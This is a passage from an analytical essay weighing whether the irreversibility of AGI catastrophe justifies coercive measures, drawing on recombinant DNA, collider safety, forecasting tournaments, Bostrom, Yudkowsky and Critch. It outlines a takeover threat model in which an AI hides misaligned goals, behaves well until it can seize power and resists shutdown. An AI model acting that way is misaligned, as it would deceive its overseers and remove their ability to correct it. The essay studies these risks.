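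### Chargaff and recombinant DNA

Biologists erred in the other direction over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to resume under strict guidelines. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists feared new genes might make harmless microbes resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer.

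The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the guidelines far too weak. In a 1976 letter to the journal *Science*, he wrote that people could stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, but "you cannot recall a new form of life." He objected especially to the choice of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, because he expected the altered bacteria to get out of the laboratory and into people. He wanted researchers to use microbes that could not live in humans, and suggested eventually moving all the work to one place, such as Fort Detrick in Maryland.

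Experts disagreed sharply about the safety of recombinant DNA. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at Caltech, feared the consequences of breaching a natural barrier between species. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, was so sure the technique was safe that he publicly offered to drink some recombinant DNA.

Within about four years, scientists who had called for the pause were saying their fears had been exaggerated. Experts agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not settle in a normal gut, and the altered organisms tested competed poorly with their unaltered relatives. Biologists also found that genes move between species in nature. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, most of the work was unregulated, and some of it had reached high-school classrooms.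 In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) also think the fears were greatly overstated.

Chargaff was right that nobody could recall a released bacterium. But he did not show that it would spread widely, or that it would do great harm if it did, and a permanent change can be small. The warning about mirror bacteria is stronger in this respect because it gives reasons why immune systems and predators might fail to stop them.

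The safe record does not show that the pause was foolish. Scientists accepted it voluntarily, it lasted less than a year, and it gave them time to design safer experiments while they knew very little. Knowing so little would have been a very poor reason for a drastic measure such as bombing a laboratory.

### What cosmic rays can prove

Some people feared that particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light, would destroy the Earth. People raised this fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State shortly before it opened in 2000. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possibilities in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collider might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might disturb empty space violently enough to change it into a different state, and the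 change would spread outwards at the speed of light. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn ordinary matter into more of itself.

A strangelet disaster would require several unlikely conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable, and even tiny lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage. The collider would have to produce such lumps, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged. The physicists thought the last two conditions especially implausible.

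They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years. About 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us, and RHIC was expected to add about 2 × 10^11. If none of the natural collisions changed the state of space, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about

2 × 10^11 / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

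Similarly, about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon's surface, and the Moon is still there.

These arguments are good, but weaker than their numbers suggest. If a cosmic ray had destroyed this part of space, nobody would be here, so every observer finds that no such disaster has happened, however great the danger. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this by considering how early in the universe's history the Earth formed. They still found that such disasters must be rarer than about one in a billion years, which is reassuring, but much less so than 10^−36.

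The Moon argument has a different weakness, which is that a strangelet made there by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it did any harm, whereas one made by two colliding beams could be almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore based their limit on the rate at which stars explode. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the lowest published limit on the risk from RHIC as 2 × 10^−8. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) notes that Jaffe's team later conceded that all the limits from nature could fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties. The team then relied on theory, which Kent's criticisms did not affect.

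In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent was also troubled by what physicists called safe, and quoted the claim by Dar's team that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At the upper limit on the risk, 2 × 10^−8 per ten-year run, the expected number of catastrophes over that time is one, which gives about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Even a single run at that risk would kill 120 people in expectation, with six billion people alive. The true risk could be far below the limit, or zero, but the limit alone did not prove that it was.

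A more general problem is that a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of error. The assumed chance of a flaw is at the low end of an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues, that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do.

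Physicists have already had to replace one argument that colliders are safe. Frank Wilczek gave theoretical reasons for thinking that colliders of the time could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined them, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) therefore uses evidence from white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. If colliders could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have made them too, and those black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be billions of years old. A second, independent argument is valuable because it can hold even if the first fails. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

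No comparable evidence exists for AGI. Cosmic rays produce collisions like those in a particle collider, but no natural process has tested billions of artificial minds. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why it is unsafe to assume that any possible disaster would already have happened. Even over billions of years, chance events produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands a system can search directly for dangerous arrangements.

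Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could start one that spread across all the sand, because burning magnesium is hot enough to release more oxygen from carbon dioxide. The idea would sound absurd to them until they understood the chemistry. The American admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

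### The precautionary principle

One response to this ignorance is to require proof of safety. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues argue that if an action might cause severe harm to the public worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. They say the people who want to act must provide the evidence.

Taleb and his colleagues restrict the precautionary principle to ruin, which is harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves it unable to recover. For local harm, they allow ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore exempt nuclear power on a modest scale, since an accident damages one region. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because altered plants can spread, and farmers around the world could come to depend on the same few varieties.

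This is close to the distinction between bounded and unbounded harm, and the classification of nuclear power is convincing. But critics can label almost anything a risk of ruin. Conventional plant breeders also sell new varieties worldwide. Berg and Singer complain that regulators treat these varieties more leniently than genetically modified ones, although conventional breeding is likely to introduce genetic changes that nobody has identified. Taleb's team answers that traditional breeding proceeds in small steps, so failures show up locally before they spread. That makes genetic modification different from older farming methods, but less different from modern breeding, because seed companies can distribute a new variety very quickly.

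Someone might also argue that banning genetic modification risks ruin, because a world without hardier crops would be less able to survive a nuclear winter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected more generally that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because every option carries risks and so the principle forbids inaction too.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that existing genetically modified crops were worse for human health than conventional ones. Taleb's team would reply that evidence of ruin may arrive too late to act on. That is true, but the same reply could be made about a danger that does not exist, so it does not help distinguish real dangers from imagined ones.

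### What would count as a credible mechanism

The usual reply is that a warning deserves this treatment only if it comes with a credible mechanism. How much detail to demand depends on what the warning is meant to justify. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986 after NASA officials pressed for a launch despite engineers' warnings that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. Managers said they aimed for a risk of about one in 100,000 per launch, but engineers estimated the actual risk at about one in 100.

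Price acknowledges the objection that his rule could prohibit almost anything if someone claims it could cause a large enough disaster. He answers that people should rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Expert concern is a good reason to investigate but a much weaker reason to attack someone, because if the warning is false, an investigation does little harm while an attack may kill people. Experts also disagree, as they did over recombinant DNA.

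The historical cases suggest four things to ask for before accepting that a harm could be permanent.

1. Someone can describe each step from using the technology to the harm, and other people can check those steps separately.
2. The account explains why the harm would keep spreading instead of dying out.
3. It explains why survivors could not recover, if there are any.
4. Its supporters can say what evidence would show them to be wrong.

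Teller's fear met all four conditions in 1942, but the calculation contradicted it. Chargaff's fear met few. The strangelet theory met most but needed several improbable assumptions. The nuclear winter theory met the first and last conditions well, though its supporters have found it harder to show that survivors could never rebuild.

There is a fairly complete theoretical account of how AGI could cause permanent harm. A system acquires the wrong goals, hides them, gains power, and then prevents people from taking it back. Tests in 2026 provided evidence of deception and attacks on real targets, but nobody has observed an AI gain lasting power over a society. There is also no formula for predicting this step like the one that compares energy gains with losses to determine whether the atmosphere could ignite.

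The fourth condition is the hardest for AGI, because a misaligned system might behave well until it could take over. This theory could be right, but its supporters need to name some finding other than good behaviour that would reassure them. It could be a reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal workings, or proof that the system lacks an ability the takeover would require.

Insisting on a mechanism can also mean missing a danger. In 1950 nobody could have met these conditions for nuclear winter. A government that followed the rule would have avoided some false alarms about biology but missed the climate risk from soot.

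### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

People can estimate risks that they cannot calculate. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. They asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at short-term prediction, to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction from various dangers by 2100, and to try to persuade one another. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

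Nearly every extinction would also be a catastrophe in this sense, so dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how likely each kind of catastrophe would be to cause extinction. The table uses median forecasts, and the experts are specialists in each subject.

| Danger and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Share that would be final |
|---|---|---|---|
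| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens, experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe almost ten times as likely to be final as a nuclear one, and experts thought it almost four times as likely. This supports the irreversibility criterion as a claim about degree. But even by the AI experts' estimates, three in four AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The biology experts thought an engineered pandemic at least as likely to be final as an AI catastrophe, so by their estimates AGI is not unique in this respect.

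The two groups disagreed about AI mainly over how likely a catastrophe was, and less over how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For engineered pathogens, they disagreed mainly over the second question. Their catastrophe forecasts differed by a factor of about four and their extinction forecasts by a factor of 100. Only about a dozen of the experts specialised in biological risks, so a few different answers could have changed the pathogen figures considerably.

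These shares are also rough because a ratio of two medians may not match what any one forecaster believed. In addition, the definition of extinction excludes two permanent outcomes, a collapse from which people never recover and an AI takeover that keeps them alive. Including these would raise the shares, but the tournament did not measure by how much.

An older survey gives a similar ranking for AI and nuclear war. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants how likely each danger was to kill at least a billion people by 2100, and how likely it was to cause extinction. The median answers for superintelligent AI were 5% and 5%, which implies that every AI disaster of that size would cause extinction. The medians were 10% and 1% for nuclear war, and 10% and 2% for an engineered pandemic, which implies that one in ten such wars and one in five such pandemics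 would cause extinction. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover all existential catastrophes over the next century, not just extinction. He gives one in ten for unaligned AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, about one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in six overall. He gives no matching figures for recoverable catastrophes, so his estimates can't be used to calculate the same share. His figure for AI is about three times the tournament experts' extinction forecast and 26 times the superforecasters'. He meant such numbers to show only the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is reasonable to see them as partly guesswork.

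AI researchers' answers also vary with how the question is worded. In a survey of 2,778 of them published in 2024, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%.

The tournament is now mainly a record of what people thought before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, checked the near-term predictions in 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute also could not tell from near-term accuracy whether the more or the less worried forecasters were right about the long run.

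Some later forecasts concern much smaller disasters. In a 2025 study by the same institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. An epidemic of that size would kill about one person in 80,000, so the forecast is little help in estimating how often an engineered disease would be final. The surprise about mathematics is a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner, but it also doesn't show whether an AI catastrophe would be final one time in five or nearly every time.

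## Whether the criterion rescues the proliferation argument

Even if the forecasters are right that an AI catastrophe is several times as likely to be permanent as a nuclear one, a defender of the proliferation argument still has to answer the comparison with the atomic bomb. To do so, they have to show that permanence justifies coercing AGI developers when coercing the Soviet Union was unjustified, and that the coercion would not itself risk a permanent loss.

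### Bostrom's easy nukes

One influential argument for drastic control of technology does not depend on permanence. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

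Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and tries to keep it secret, but he can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closes physics departments, students and staff wonder what the danger is, and some work it out. Once the secret is out, the police can confiscate glass and batteries and raid people's homes, but extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens still destroy many cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society collapses so far that nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

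The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features.

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
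3. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He deliberately sets the bar for devastation below existential catastrophe, though he mentions a version of the hypothesis that requires one. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that the harm only has to be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the remedy. Someone who distrusts government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, and someone who values national sovereignty might still prefer a world government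 to a nuclear holocaust.

If Bostrom is right, permanence is not what justifies coercion. Each bomb in his example destroys one city, and the devastation comes from the number of attackers. If one person in five million destroyed a city of a million people, 1,600 attacks would kill 1.6 billion, or 20% of humanity. More than six billion people would survive, and most of us would still want severe restrictions to prevent the attacks. The real world differs from his example mainly in that fewer people can build a bomb, because it takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make.

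A defender of the irreversibility criterion can reply that surveillance is a much milder remedy than war. People who would accept police searches to save a billion lives might refuse to start a war that kills a billion, because it would take as many lives as it saved. Only preventing a far larger loss, such as the loss of humanity's whole future, could justify that war. I think this is right, but it gives permanence a smaller role. Coercion can be justified without permanence, though the most destructive kinds might not be. A pivotal act that destroyed computer chips and hurt nobody would not be among those kinds.

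### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs or computer hacking, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

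This is good evidence against a steady rise before 2018, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which would be a sudden break from the previous trend. Newer evidence comes from computer security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group with such a model could do what once took a team of experts, though breaking into computers is far less harmful than killing 15% of humanity.

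Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". For every unlikely scenario in which stronger government saves civilisation, there may be another in which it ruins civilisation, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Bostrom wrote almost nothing about the dangers of worldwide policing because he thought people already understood them. Hanson thinks some of those dangers may be as unfamiliar as easy nukes, and that researchers should look for them too.

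### What the argument needs besides high stakes

Let L be the loss from a disaster, p₀ its probability if nobody uses coercion, p₁ its probability if someone does, and C the expected harm from the coercion. Judged by its consequences, coercion is worthwhile only if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

and only if no milder policy would do better. Permanence makes L larger. It has no direct effect on the probabilities, on C or on the alternatives. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay about Bostrom's paper, quotes his own statement that the case for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that his hypothesis is true.

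So besides high stakes, the argument for stopping AGI developers by force requires four things.

1. Disaster is likely if nobody intervenes.
2. Many different actors will be able to cause it, so persuading one or two of them is not enough.
3. Force would greatly reduce the danger.
4. No milder policy would reduce it about as much.

People disagree widely about how likely disaster is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Both estimates concern the same permanent loss, so permanence cannot explain why one supports drastic measures and the other does not.

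The second and third requirements partly conflict. If AGI requires huge numbers of specialised chips, few actors can build it, and inspectors can find the ones who try. If anyone can eventually build it on ordinary computers, the danger is closer to that of easy nukes, but a ban would need the kind of policing that fails in Bostrom's example.

Yudkowsky himself insists that high stakes cannot justify a measure that does not work. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues against individual attacks on AI companies by comparing them to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which would not cure the child however certain the diagnosis. If someone ruined one company, he says, its rivals would buy the chips instead, and shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

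AGI might differ from the bomb because its first owner could have the power to stop every rival, which the United States lacked in the 1940s, and might be able to use that power without killing anyone. If the United States had owned a device in 1946 that could harmlessly disable every reactor and enrichment plant in the world, many people who are appalled by the idea of an atomic ultimatum would object much less to using the device, even though the harm from a nuclear war would be just as permanent. That suggests they object mainly to the harm an ultimatum could have done and the poor chance that it would have worked.

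This difference is a better defence of the proliferation argument than permanence is. But it helps only if the first AGI is aligned and its owner gets far enough ahead to use it before anyone else catches up.

### Risking nuclear war to prevent extinction

In the TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should openly rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and should run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. Many readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he supports the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons, and that he meant destroying a data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He also argued that governments with this policy should announce it well in advance, even if they were wrong about AI, because a rival that expected them to back down might stumble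 into war.

In his 2026 essay, he applies the policy to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks other countries should tell it to shut the centre down, and destroy the centre with conventional weapons if it refused. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk.

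In the 2022 list that MIRI published, he also said he would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with a "less than fifty percent" chance of killing more than a billion people. Just under that limit, the expected toll would be about 500 million deaths or more. He meant this mainly to show how bad he thinks the present prospects are. He added that anyone who could get the risk that low could probably get it below 5% with slightly more effort. Accepting such odds is reasonable for someone who thinks the alternative is that everybody dies.

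The people who disagreed with Yudkowsky in the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post about the TIME article, disagreed about probabilities. Few denied that extinction would be worse than nuclear war. One wrote that greatly increasing the risk of nuclear war makes sense if doom is otherwise more than 99% likely, but is "absolutely insane" if the chance is below 20%. Another argued that people who think doom is far more likely than most experts do should be wary of extreme actions based on their estimate, because otherwise such actions will go ahead even when most experts think they will do harm. This commenter was less worried about a proposal addressed to governments, since governments also listen to other experts.

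A third pointed out that Israel's airstrikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did not lead to war. But as someone replied, Israel has nuclear weapons and those countries did not, so the strikes are poor evidence of what would happen after an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

### How much risk of war would be worth taking

A simple calculation shows how far the answer depends on the probabilities. Suppose that enforcing a ban on AGI adds a probability q of a war that kills 5 billion of the 8 billion people now alive, roughly the toll in the largest war in the famine model. Suppose also that the ban lowers the risk of extinction by an amount d. Counting only people alive today, the ban saves more lives than it costs if 8d > 5q, or

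d > 0.625q

A ban that added a 10% risk of war would therefore have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 6.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. The table works backwards from some estimates of the danger, assuming the ban would remove all of it.

| Extinction risk removed | Largest added risk of war worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 0.6% |
| 3% (AI experts, by 2100) | 4.8% |
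| 10% (the low end of Hubinger's estimate, within a decade) | 16% |
| 62.5% | 100% |

If the risk of extinction is above 62.5%, even a certain war would be better than leaving the danger in place, so Yudkowsky's ranking follows from his estimate. The commenter who called the policy insane below 20% was too harsh, because removing a 20% risk of extinction would be worth up to a 32% added risk of war. But a real ban would probably remove only part of the danger. If it only delayed AGI and cut the risk from 20% to 18%, the highest added risk of war worth accepting would fall to 3.2%.

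The calculation also treats a death the policy causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent. Someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad would double the required reduction, to 1.25q.

Counting future people lowers the bar steeply, as the irreversibility criterion implies. If F is the expected number of future lives in billions, and r is the chance that civilisation recovers from the war, the condition becomes

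d > q × (5 + (1 − r)F) / (8 + F)

The table gives the reduction in extinction risk that would justify a 10% added risk of war.

| Expected future lives | War always recoverable | 5% chance of no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 points | 6.25 points |
| 100 billion | 0.46 points | 0.93 points |
| 10^16 | 0.000005 points | 0.5 points |

If 10^16 future lives are at stake and civilisation is certain to recover from the war, governments should accept a one-in-ten chance of killing 5 billion people to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 20 million, which is fanaticism again. But if the war has even a 5% chance of ending civilisation for good, the required reduction is at least half a percentage point, however large the future is. Permanence can make an enormous difference only if civilisation would almost certainly recover, and the evidence about rebuilding after a nuclear war is not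 good enough to show that it would.

### When the remedy could be permanent too

War is one of three ways the remedy might cause a permanent loss. The AGI that carries out a pivotal act could also be misaligned and kill everyone, or the act could succeed and leave behind a world government that nobody can ever remove.

Let p be the chance that doing nothing ends in extinction, and f the chance that the pivotal act itself kills everyone. If the act succeeds, let g be the chance that it leads to an irremovable regime, and v the share of the future's value that such a regime would destroy. Assuming that success removes the original danger, and ignoring other harms, the act is better than doing nothing only if

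f + (1 − f)gv < p

For example, if the act has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 20% chance of creating an irremovable regime under which 80% of the future's value is lost, the left-hand side is about 20%. Someone who puts the danger of doing nothing at 10% should then oppose the act, and someone who thinks doom is nearly certain without it should support it.

The size of the future cancels out of this condition because it multiplies both sides equally. A future of 10^16 lives makes a permanent loss worse by the same factor whether the original danger or the remedy causes it. So once the remedy carries a real risk of permanent loss, permanence gives no reason to prefer it to doing nothing, and the choice depends only on the probabilities.

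The chance of an irremovable regime may be hard to keep low. Bostrom notes that a world with a dangerous technology stays vulnerable until someone invents a defence against it or people lose the ability to produce it. If no defence is possible, the policing has to continue indefinitely, and a government that holds that much power for that long has many chances to make itself permanent.

Even a peaceful ban could last too long. Bostrom thinks that halting all technological development could be an existential catastrophe. A moratorium on AGI is far narrower, and later generations could lift it if they learned how to build AGI safely. Lifting it would be much easier if ordinary governments enforced it than if an AI did, which is a strong reason to prefer a treaty to a pivotal act.

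### Critch's objections and the replies

Planning a pivotal act might do harm even if nobody carries it out. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch argues that if a company intends to shut down its rivals by force, those rivals will fear it and race to get AGI first. The company would also have to hire people willing to attack other firms, and these people might come to distrust one another. If the company did get AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

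One of Bostrom's examples shows how such rivalry can lead people to risk everyone's future. Suppose careful calculations had given the first atomic bomb a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

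Critch also thinks the argument for pivotal acts overlooks the help others could give. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help introduce regulation. Critch does not object to humanity having some means of disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, only to AGI companies planning to build and use it themselves.

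Commenters doubted that demonstrations would be enough. One pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists had demonstrated frightening results, and regulators had plenty of ideas, yet the world had not banned the research. They added that AI would be harder to ban, because its dangers are less obvious and there is much more money in it.

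This commenter also argued that it would be far easier for one group to act alone than to get all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that this ignores the harm done by the intention to act alone, before anyone acts. The commenter replied that acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others would react. Neither had evidence for the size of these effects, and a difference of several orders of magnitude would need a lot of evidence.

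By September 2026, Axios had reported that OpenAI had unveiled capabilities so dramatic that its own leaders invoked the arrival of AGI, and that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These were clear warnings to outsiders, but the companies were still racing.

Instead of a pivotal act, Critch proposes that many states and companies build the defences together. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of a network of devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any hardware running a rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the network would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

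These questions are fair, but they apply at least as much to a pivotal act. Sharing the work among many states does not remove the need for force, but several governments would have to agree before anyone used it, and some could withdraw if the others abused it. This would make the network less likely to become a permanent regime. The drawback is that any of these governments could also block the use of force.

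### Treaties and mutual sabotage

MIRI's own proposals have moved away from pivotal acts. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four futures. In the first, countries build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and then agree to use it. In the second, one country develops advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide. In the third, governments regulate as lightly as they do now. In the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. The report finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the first.

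In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one form of such a halt. Their draft would stop dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using today's safe applications. In Yudkowsky's summary, MIRI's draft treaty would gather the expensive chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision.

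Yudkowsky now cites the history of nuclear weapons in support of such a treaty. He observes that people who feared the spread of the bomb built an international system to limit it rather than attacking uranium companies, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of that system despite hating each other. The comparison with nuclear weapons is no longer a difficulty for someone who argues this way, because it supports the milder remedy.

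The nuclear system has only partly succeeded, and nine countries now have the bomb. That may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, because each new owner adds to a risk that deterrence can restrain. Yudkowsky thinks a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because a single violator could kill everyone. If 20 groups tried to break the ban and inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 20 would be only 12%. At 99% per group, it would be 82%.

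*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. This does not require a treaty. It also partly answers the objection that threats cannot prevent accidents, because starting the project is a deliberate choice, and a government can deter a developer from making it.

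Another advantage of sabotage is that people can repair most of the damage. The developer of a wrecked training run loses money and time, but can start again if the fear behind the attack turns out to be mistaken. For the same reason, the threat of sabotage can only delay development. It also relies on each state knowing what its rivals are building, and a strike on a data centre could start the war that the earlier calculation includes as a harm.

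The last step of the proliferation argument concludes that whoever first has an aligned AGI must use it to stop all the others. The two alternative policies weaken this step because they are easier to reverse, though either could fail. Defending the conclusion requires showing that they would probably fail, and the permanence of the harm is not evidence of that.

### Irreversibility in a company's rules

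AI companies already use irreversibility when deciding which dangers to prepare for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks an AI capability if the harm it could enable meets five criteria.

1. Plausible: someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: the company can test how close its models are to that capability.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
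4. Net new: people could not already do it with the tools available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

So a harm can qualify by being sudden, even if people could recover from it completely. The severity threshold is also very low compared with existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's 1.2 billion deaths are more than a hundred thousand times a few thousand. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, likewise defines systemic risk in terms of severe harm.

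Three kinds of capability met the criteria in OpenAI's framework in 2025: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Only the last is close to the danger feared in the proliferation argument, and OpenAI describes its risk as "potentially irremediable". But OpenAI treats an engineered disease that could kill millions in much the same way. If a model reaches the highest danger level, Critical, in any of the three areas, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

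This list does not include an AI's ability to copy itself, gain resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI placed that ability in a lower category for further research, partly because nobody had worked out in enough detail how it would cause severe harm. Yet an AI would need this ability, among others, to make its control permanent. Requiring a well-understood path to harm can therefore mean that the most permanent dangers get less attention, because they are also the hardest to describe in advance.

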